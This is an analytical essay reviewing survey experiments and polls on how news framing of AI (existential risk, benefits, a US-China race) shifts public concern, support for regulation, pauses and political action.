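Only one estimate suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result was highly significant before the correction, but afterwards the p-value was 0.051. That is just above the 0.05 threshold, so it doesn't prove there was no effect. The third study is better evidence against distraction. It had a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11, and the published p-value implies a margin of error from about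 −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. The second study's results are also mixed, since the same headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, though less serious.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, suggests in its title that fear of one danger can increase fear of another. The first study supports this, because headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller in the third study and no longer significant after the correction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes draws a more modest conclusion, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

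Respondents in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" to include everyone dying. Perhaps they gave every serious harm a similar score, or didn't imagine the catastrophe very literally. Either way, many of them do not seem to have applied anything like Price's rule, which depends on extinction being far worse than other harms.

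A rating scale also lets people avoid the choice that worries the critics. A respondent can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a person with one evening to write to her representative has to choose one. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank the risks in their first two studies and measured support for AI governance and policies in the second. Their article gives no estimates for either measure, so it provides evidence about concern but not about whether existential headlines make people want different laws.

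Longer exposure to the subject might have more effect than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI was 70%. However, people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the study had no comparison group.

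### Regulators and funders

The distraction hypothesis is harder to dismiss for institutions, because their time and money are limited in a way that a reader's concern is not. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI. Its members may care just as much about biased policing after reading articles on extinction, but each day they spend on loss of control leaves one less for facial recognition. A survey of the members' concerns would not detect this trade-off.

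Freire and colleagues make the same distinction. They think Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. They also cite an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates the distraction argument by considering whether talk of existential risk has turned politicians towards the distant future, and whether such a focus would hinder efforts to address current harms. It concludes that these claims are largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This is useful evidence against a crude version of the hypothesis. But attention to immediate harms might have grown faster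 if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no control group of governments with which to test this.

Politicians have heard the warnings, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give examples from the European Union and California. But politicians' interest can fade. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris after two years of conferences on AI safety. Brookings welcomed the change for the time being because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. It therefore treats the two kinds of risk as competing for official attention, though it also wants policymakers to understand the existential threat.

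### Fear, hope and belief that regulation works

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford studied views on policy by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk, written for the study, or to join a control group. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

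The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fear article's readers chose the highest answer, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low".

By contrast, all three articles increased support for regulation, measured by a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

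That result looks puzzling at first, because people who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. But readers of the hope article were more inclined to think that regulation would be effective, and they found the article more credible.

Whether people believe regulation works matters because even a frightened person has little reason to support a measure she expects to fail. Suppose one reader rates the danger at 8 out of 10 and thinks an agency would remove a tenth of it, while another rates the danger at 5 and thinks the agency would remove half. The first reader expects the agency to reduce the danger by 0.8 points and the second expects 2.5, so the second has more reason to support it despite being much less afraid. In the weighted-sum model, fear increases the weight a person gives to preventing accidents, and confidence in the agency increases how well she thinks the law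 would prevent them.

Alarming articles may even undermine that confidence, as they seemed to when Hou and colleagues asked readers about safety testing. A newspaper that describes unstoppable machines in detail and mentions a licensing bill only in the last paragraph could leave its readers alarmed but unimpressed by the bill.

The dissertation also measured support for a six-month pause on certain kinds of AI development, similar to the one an open letter demanded in 2023. The question included a short overview of different opinions. Here the fear article had the strongest effect. Readers who felt afraid were more supportive of a pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive. Women and older people also supported it more.

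Hope might increase support for an agency but not for a pause, because someone who believes that careful oversight can make AI safe has a reason to want the oversight and less reason to stop development while it is being set up. The table of Halden stories listed licences and a pause together, but readers may prefer one or the other depending on whether the article ends with a solution.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The student measured people's emotions and beliefs after they read the articles but did not vary the two separately, so people who already wanted an agency might simply have said that it would work. Each tone had only one article, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. A stronger experiment would keep the description of the danger the same and change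 only the claim about whether regulation works.

Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about message tests in which existential risk comes last, such as the one behind Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*. The same subject can have different effects depending on how a writer handles it and what the survey measures.

### When the story is about benefits

Most studies find more positive than negative AI coverage, so stories about how AI could help people may matter at least as much as stories about extinction. Three experiments compared the effects of emphasizing AI's benefits with those of emphasizing its dangers.

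Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used the shortest texts. In March 2020, they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

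The survey combined answers to three questions, about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether, into an index of support for AI from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 after the social progress sentence, 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. The social progress and Pandora's box groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the control group. These results are consistent with a weak effect in both directions. The margin of error for comparisons with the control group was roughly 0.12, so the experiment was too small to detect a shift of 0.09 reliably.

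Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Each respondent saw an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, friendly-looking robots, murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no difference on average, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the social progress sentence came with the speaker and Siri logo, and lowest (2.22) when the Pandora's box sentence came with the murderous machines.

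A picture of a Terminator may need a caption before people connect it to policy, because it first reminds many of them of a film. But the gap of almost half a point probably exaggerates the effect. Four texts and four sets of pictures made sixteen combinations, and the highest and lowest of sixteen averages will usually be some way apart even by chance.

Longer texts had larger effects in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. The researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Some read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". Others read a 405-word article on AI's risks, and a control group read only a definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the first article described personalised teaching, while the second raised the risk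 that students might never learn to write.

On a seven-point scale, the benefits article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.40 points more positive, while the risks article made them 0.80 points more negative. The benefits article raised support for further development by 0.24 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. The risks article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The benefits article had no significant effect on it, although the researchers had expected a reduction.

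The risks article also lowered trust in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points and led readers to agree more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. Taken literally, that principle would stop almost any release, so it is closer to a pause than the question about federal regulation is. The benefits article changed neither attitude.

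These effects may be somewhat inaccurate because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it may have kept some impatient respondents of the kind removed from the other two groups. The risks article was mainly about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, and had little in common with the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a broad negative story can do, but provides little evidence about the existential-threat frame.

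### A building that saves energy, a search that wastes it

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, focused on energy, with 2,142 American participants. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientist or study and the other a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

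Answers were on a scale from −100 to +100. The positive text made people's view of AI's effect on the environment 20.5 points more favourable, and the negative text made it 29.4 points less favourable. Views on policy changed less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the control group, fell by 4.2 points after the positive text and rose by 5.4 after the negative one. Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text and fell by 6.3 after the negative one.

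Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but this claim is too strong. The combined result had a one-sided p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test counts only changes in the predicted direction, so it is easier to pass. The test is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but under a more cautious two-sided test, which doubles the p-values, even the negative text's effect on regulation narrowly misses the threshold (0.027 × 2 = 0.054). The evidence that the positive text affected support for subsidies is much stronger.

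Support for regulation changed only about a fifth as much as people's beliefs about the environment did, whichever text they read. Support for subsidies changed about three-quarters as much as those beliefs after the positive text (15.4 ÷ 20.5). The most likely explanation is that the positive text was about energy use in buildings and the subsidy was for heating and cooling them, so the policy closely matched the text. Regulating AI companies is a less obvious response to that text. Brodeur and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

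Some respondents nevertheless seem to have treated AI as a single thing. After reading about efficient buildings, people without a paid chatbot subscription said they were more likely to buy one. The negative text about energy made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. A story about one use of AI can affect opinion about quite different uses, although the effects on policy views were largest where the story and the measure matched.

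### A ban, a pause, an agency or a subsidy

The experiments' results can seem to conflict on whether stories change support for AI policy, partly because the experiments covered different policies. The table sorts the results by measure and includes Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with the fictional assistant Corion.

| Experiment | Ban | Pause | Regulation | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
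| Pauketat and colleagues | No clear change when AI is autonomous; inconsistent when it is sentient | | | |
| Oxford dissertation | | Rose most after the fear article | Rose after all three articles | |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Only as part of an index | | | Only as part of an index |
| *Science Communication* experiment | | | Rose after risks; no clear change after benefits | |
| Brodeur and colleagues | | | Rose after energy costs; no clear fall after energy savings | Rose after energy savings; fell less after energy costs |

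The studies agree most about regulation. Negative stories raised support for it in every experiment that measured it separately, while positive stories about benefits did not clearly reduce it. Someone who reads that AI will improve medicine can still want AI regulated, just as patients who welcome new drugs usually want drugs regulated. If this holds outside surveys, extensive optimistic coverage would weaken support for regulation less than campaigners might fear, and would do more to increase support for public spending on AI.

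The evidence on a pause comes almost entirely from one dissertation, and the evidence on bans is weaker. Bingaman and colleagues combined the ban question with two others into one score, so a person who wanted less public funding but no ban could score the same as someone with the opposite views. Pauketat and colleagues asked about bans separately, but their story was not about the end of humanity. None of these experiments gave people a story about extinction and then reported support for a ban separately.

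Polls cannot fill this gap, because they measure support without testing what changed it, and the results also depend on which alternatives respondents are given. Common Dreams reports a survey by the polling firm Data for Progress in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Yet the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most supported measures for deploying AI safely rather than an outright ban or no rules at all. These results are compatible, because a voter can support a pause when asked about a single bill and still choose something milder when offered several approaches.

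## AI as a race between nations

People who oppose a pause on AI development often use an argument typical of the race frame, that China would not pause. They can make the same argument against milder proposals, such as licences, safety tests or privacy rules.

### How a rival becomes a reason not to regulate

The argument has four steps:

1. A rival exists. China wants to overtake the United States in the same technology.
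2. Leadership is decisive. The country that gets ahead will gain a lasting military or economic advantage.
3. Regulation slows the leader. American companies would spend time and money on compliance that their Chinese competitors would not.
4. Regulation is therefore dangerous, because it could hand China the lead.

The first three steps show only that regulation has a cost. The fourth follows only if that cost is greater than the benefit:

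(rise in the chance of losing the lead) × (harm from losing it) > (fall in the chance of an accident) × (harm from the accident)

Suppose a licensing law raises the chance that China takes the lead from 30% to 32% and cuts the chance of a serious AI accident from 10% to 6%. An opponent of the law has to believe that losing the lead would be more than twice as bad as the accident (0.04 ÷ 0.02). If she thinks the law would raise China's chance to 50%, she only has to believe that losing the lead would be more than a fifth as bad (0.04 ÷ 0.20).

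A story that presents AI purely as a race leaves out the benefits of a law that would slow development. It also treats China's behaviour as fixed. If both countries slowed down under an agreement, the law might not change the chance of losing the lead at all.

### Subsidies, chips and state laws

When AI is framed as a race between nations, it is easy to justify subsidies, military contracts and quick permits for data centres, which speed up American developers, and export controls on advanced chips, which slow down Chinese ones. A federal law that overrides state rules also fits, because it saves companies from meeting many different sets of requirements. Licences and other domestic limits start to look naive, as do pauses and treaties. In this framing, a pause gives China time to catch up, and a treaty restrains only the countries that keep their word.

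But the race frame does not settle even the question of export controls, because people disagree about what winning means. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the frame in the AI publication Transformer, describes two versions. Under President Biden, influential officials and advisers thought that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would gain an irreversible advantage. In October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

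Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described winning the race as having the world run on American technology. On that view, it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided". So people who accept the race frame can disagree about whether to sell China a given chip.

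### The AI Action Plan and the lobbyists

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that America is racing other countries for "global dominance" in the technology. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up the construction of AI infrastructure, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Department of Defense. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* calls this approach technonationalism and notes that the plan combines export controls with minimal oversight.

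In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the ban as the fullest expression of the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. It also quotes Vice President Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

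Companies used the argument well before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described in 2023 how industry lobbyists had used the same reasoning against antitrust and privacy bills. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter saying that antitrust legislation could hurt the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

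More recent campaigns have been about AI itself. In 2024 California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used the race to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

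This history shows who used the frame and what they asked for, but not how much it affected policy. Without the frame, an administration that already disliked regulation might have written much the same plan and justified it with jobs or growth. The Biden administration also saw AI as a race with China, yet it issued the executive order on AI that Trump revoked on his first day in office.

### Doubts about the race

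Some critics doubt that China is running the same race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the story of a race towards a decisive advantage is a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. If American officials speed up because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials have a reason to do the same. Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, points out that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry, most urgently to help the economy.

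That is good evidence that Beijing's stated priorities differ from Silicon Valley's, but not that there is no competition. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they are pursuing AGI, though they invest far less than their American rivals. A government might also depart from its published strategy if AGI seemed close.

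Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation would not achieve it. He says leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment, and that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

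The shrinking gap supports both sides of the argument. If followers catch up within months, being first matters less, but a short delay is also more likely to change who leads. Much depends on whether a small lead could suddenly grow. If AI automates AI research, a country that is two months ahead might pull away before anyone could copy it. If research continues to spread quickly, other countries would reach the same point about two months later.

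Critics also dispute the claim that only American companies face rules. The AI Now Institute notes that China has tightened both its data protection laws and its antitrust enforcement against companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese public seems to want rules for AI too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese rules might still slow developers less than American ones, and none of this evidence measures that.

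The idea that the lead is decisive can even be an argument against racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that superintelligence might give one country global dominance, but argue that the winner might not be the United States, that fear of losing could provoke a war, and that rushed developers might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries.

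The frame can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI policy. American fear of Japanese carmakers in the 1980s fed hostility towards Asian Americans, including the hatred behind the 1982 murder of Vincent Chin. Critics see the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022 as a continuation of this pattern. It was meant to catch spies in American research institutions and led to the profiling of Asian American scientists.

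### The case for taking the race seriously

Supporters of the race frame can accept much of this, because their case holds even if China doesn't want superintelligence. It assumes only that AI matters for weapons, cyberattacks and economic power, and that the Chinese government would use an advantage in ways Americans would regret. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended the race on safety grounds, saying that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard.

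They also reasonably object that a safety rule adopted by one country alone may reduce risk very little if it only moves dangerous work to a country with weaker rules. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said that Biden's executive order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The objection is strongest against a unilateral pause on the most advanced systems, and much weaker against a rule that Halden's customers might want, such as a right to have a person review a refused claim, because Chinese developers would gain almost nothing from it.

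Supporters of the race frame also disagree about how much safety regulation to have. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for tighter export controls so that democracies build powerful AI first. He called this an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer them a share of AI's benefits in return for political reform. Laiq's *Want AI Regulation?* calls the US–China race "the defining contest of our era" and concludes that the two governments should make a deal before anything else. She compares AI to nuclear weapons, which the superpowers competed over but also limited by agreement.

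*Mainframes*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a more moderate view. It treats American leadership in strategic areas of AI as an important goal, but argues that the "arms race" label obscures which uses of AI deserve priority. That seems right, since the case for hurrying is quite different for AI that aims missiles than for AI that reads X-rays, even though the two may use similar chips.

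### Nationalism, war and common humanity

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about the race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the following year. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the relevant chapter of their report for a research programme at Oxford, describes the experiment. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three messages:

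- The **nationalist** message said that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead, and quoted an official who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The **war-risk** message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The **common-humanity** message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be disastrous but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

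Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table uses the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*. The average scores are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and exclude "don't know" answers.

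| Message | Agreed with military investment | Average score | Agreed with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message clearly changed opinion, and only on military investment. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points. GovAI reports that the message lowered agreement by 27%, but this is probably a relative change in the average score, which fell from 0.62 to 0.43. A simpler calculation from those two averages gives a drop of about 31%.

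A percentage like that depends on where zero falls on the scale. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or by 5%. The effect was about 0.16 standard deviations, which is small and similar to many effects in other experiments on AI messages. Its margin of error runs from almost no effect to about twice that size. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons, so the chance of at least one false positive was roughly one in four.

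The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Like Ladreit's experiment on layoffs, this one tested only what a message added to a story everyone had already read. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the result doesn't show that the race frame has no effect.

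The war-risk and common-humanity messages differed only in their quotations, from Musk and Hawking respectively, but only the war-risk message had a clear effect. The experiment cannot show whether people reacted to the mention of a world war, whether Hawking's hopeful ending made the danger seem manageable, or whether the two men's reputations mattered.

### Investing and cooperating at once

Across all respondents, the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other. If people had treated the two as alternatives, those who favoured one would usually have opposed the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative.

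The race frame presents a choice between competing and cooperating. Many Americans apparently did not see it that way, even though each statement mentioned a drawback for the other goal. Strong support in a poll for staying ahead of China is therefore poor evidence that the public would reject a treaty. In the weighted-sum model, a voter can give great weight to the consideration "helps China to get ahead" without it counting against every form of restraint.

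The correlation between support for cooperation and support for more military investment may be near zero partly because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them, which would hide some real opposition between the two views. In *Appendix C*, GovAI reports a correlation of −0.12 after the war-risk message and −0.06 in the control group. GovAI takes this as a sign that the message made people more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive, but a difference that small could be chance. GovAI also reports that 29% of those who supported cooperation supported more military investment, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation. Roughly half of all respondents supported each policy, so if the answers were nearly unrelated, about half of those who supported cooperation should have supported investment too.

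In a seminar abstract, Cheng (2026) reports a newer, preregistered survey experiment in which signals of a technological threat to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Another experiment attributed an identical model to the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its abilities. However, the first experiment measured feelings rather than policy views, and disliking a rival's chatbot doesn't necessarily mean opposing safety rules at home. The central claim about the race frame, that it turns the public against regulation, therefore remains largely untested.

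### Leadership with and without a price

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to show that the public shares the Action Plan's aims. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% answered 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public appears to see winning the race as "a top national priority".

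The question doesn't support that conclusion because respondents did not have to give anything up for leadership or rank it against other priorities, so their answers are weak evidence of its salience. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a very similar question with answers in words, and found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. A headline could therefore truthfully say that either 43% or 77% of Americans think leadership is important.

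Pew also found that 36% of respondents thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. A story about protecting America's lead may therefore puzzle many readers, because they don't believe the United States is ahead.

Pollsters get a different result when they ask voters to choose between stricter AI rules and leading in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if this meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

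In an earlier survey, from March 2025, Change Research asked the same 2,299 voters both kinds of question, which makes it the best evidence that these findings are compatible. Most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, but most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. Like many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, these voters want both, so a pollster can get a majority for either by choosing what to ask.

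The trade-off questions have their own biases. The word "potentially" lets people choose strict rules while still hoping to keep the lead. An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, which TIME reported, made caution even more attractive. Respondents chose between a "careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In both parties, 75% chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents could choose it for national security reasons.

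In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China. This is evidence that voters don't favor unrestrained racing, but it doesn't show that they would accept second place, since the more popular option assumes America has an advantage to use. The institute also campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

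A more even-handed question produced a narrower lead for caution. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that "might allow countries like China" to lead. Limited regulation was named as the bigger risk by 43%, strict rules by 33%, and 23% were unsure. These polls also differ in date, sample and sponsor, so only a survey that randomly assigned the questions could show how much the wording matters.

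Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported for Semafor on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that want protection from AI. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than considered it important for America to lead China in technology. The poll compared support for separate ideas, so it doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

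People who want America to stay ahead of China in AI don't necessarily want lighter regulation. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked respondents in January 2025 which kind of policy they preferred for keeping that lead, 45% chose export controls and security requirements, 25% chose subsidies and limits on regulation, and 30% were unsure. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI, but only 16% of all voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

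Public support for a treaty can also hold up when people hear that rivals might cheat. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against an international ban on weapons that can fire without a human decision. One argument against the ban was that such weapons could be more accurate than soldiers, and that countries that refused to sign or broke the treaty would gain an advantage. Sixty percent found this argument at least somewhat convincing. After reading both sides, 74% still wanted the United States to work towards the ban, including 75% of Republicans.

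## Whether changed opinion becomes political action

Most of the experiments described so far ended when participants answered a survey question. Legislators also want to know what those participants will do next, especially whether AI will affect how they vote.

### Support without salience

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 support a licensing law for advanced AI and 30,000 oppose it. Most supporters vote on other issues, and only 1% would change their vote over licensing. Among the opponents, some of whom work for AI companies or invest in them, 5% would. A representative who backs the law could gain up to 700 votes and lose up to 1,500, even though voters favour it by more than two to one.

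Policy can still change when few voters care, but then officials and organised interests mostly decide how. The Centre for Future Generations uses this argument to explain why campaigners should try to make AI more salient as well as win people over.

American opinion in 2026 fits the example fairly well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64%. Yet in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 2% of voters picked AI as the most important issue facing the country, while 29% picked the cost of living. Adding second choices brought AI to 4% and the cost of living to 45%. Also in July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which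 one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and fewer than 4% named AI.

AI looked much more important in a survey that let respondents name several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents to this October survey counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, while 85% named the economy. A question that makes respondents choose one issue is probably a better guide to behaviour, because a voter with one ballot has to weigh her concerns against each other.

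The economy also ranked first in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on the day of the midterm elections. Senior congressional staff had expected this. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% named inflation as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centres.

AI may become more salient to voters when it involves construction in their own community. According to EconoTimes, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Some voters could also vote directly on data-centre construction in local ballot measures. But someone who objects to a data centre because of her electricity bill may have no view on licensing AI.

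### Three statements and a petition

Battiston and colleagues gave people something to do besides answer questions. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

- The **optimistic** statement forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
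- The **pessimistic** statement forecast fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The **balanced** statement called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised to promote the technology while protecting workers.

Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or decline to sign any. At the end of the survey, those who had chosen a petition got a link to it.

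In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how far each statement moved those shares, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Statement | United States | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | Optimistic | −5.7* | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.6* |
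| | Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5* | +4.0* |
| | Pessimistic | +6.3* | +2.7 | +10.8* | +6.7* |
| Willing to sign a petition | Optimistic | −5.1* | −1.4 | −1.9 | −3.0* |
| | Balanced | −5.1* | −2.2 | −3.0 | −3.5* |
| | Pessimistic | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |

Most surprisingly, the balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign anything. An ordinary opinion survey would have measured only the first change, making the statement look like a success for supporters of AI regulation.

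The findings are less similar across the three countries than Battiston and colleagues suggest. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised demand for intervention about eight points more in Italy than in Germany, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The drop in willingness to sign is clear only in the United States, though the German and Italian estimates point the same way. The evidence that the optimistic statement affected demand for intervention also weakens without adjusting for differences in age, education and other characteristics, with the p-value rising from 0.033 to 0.095.

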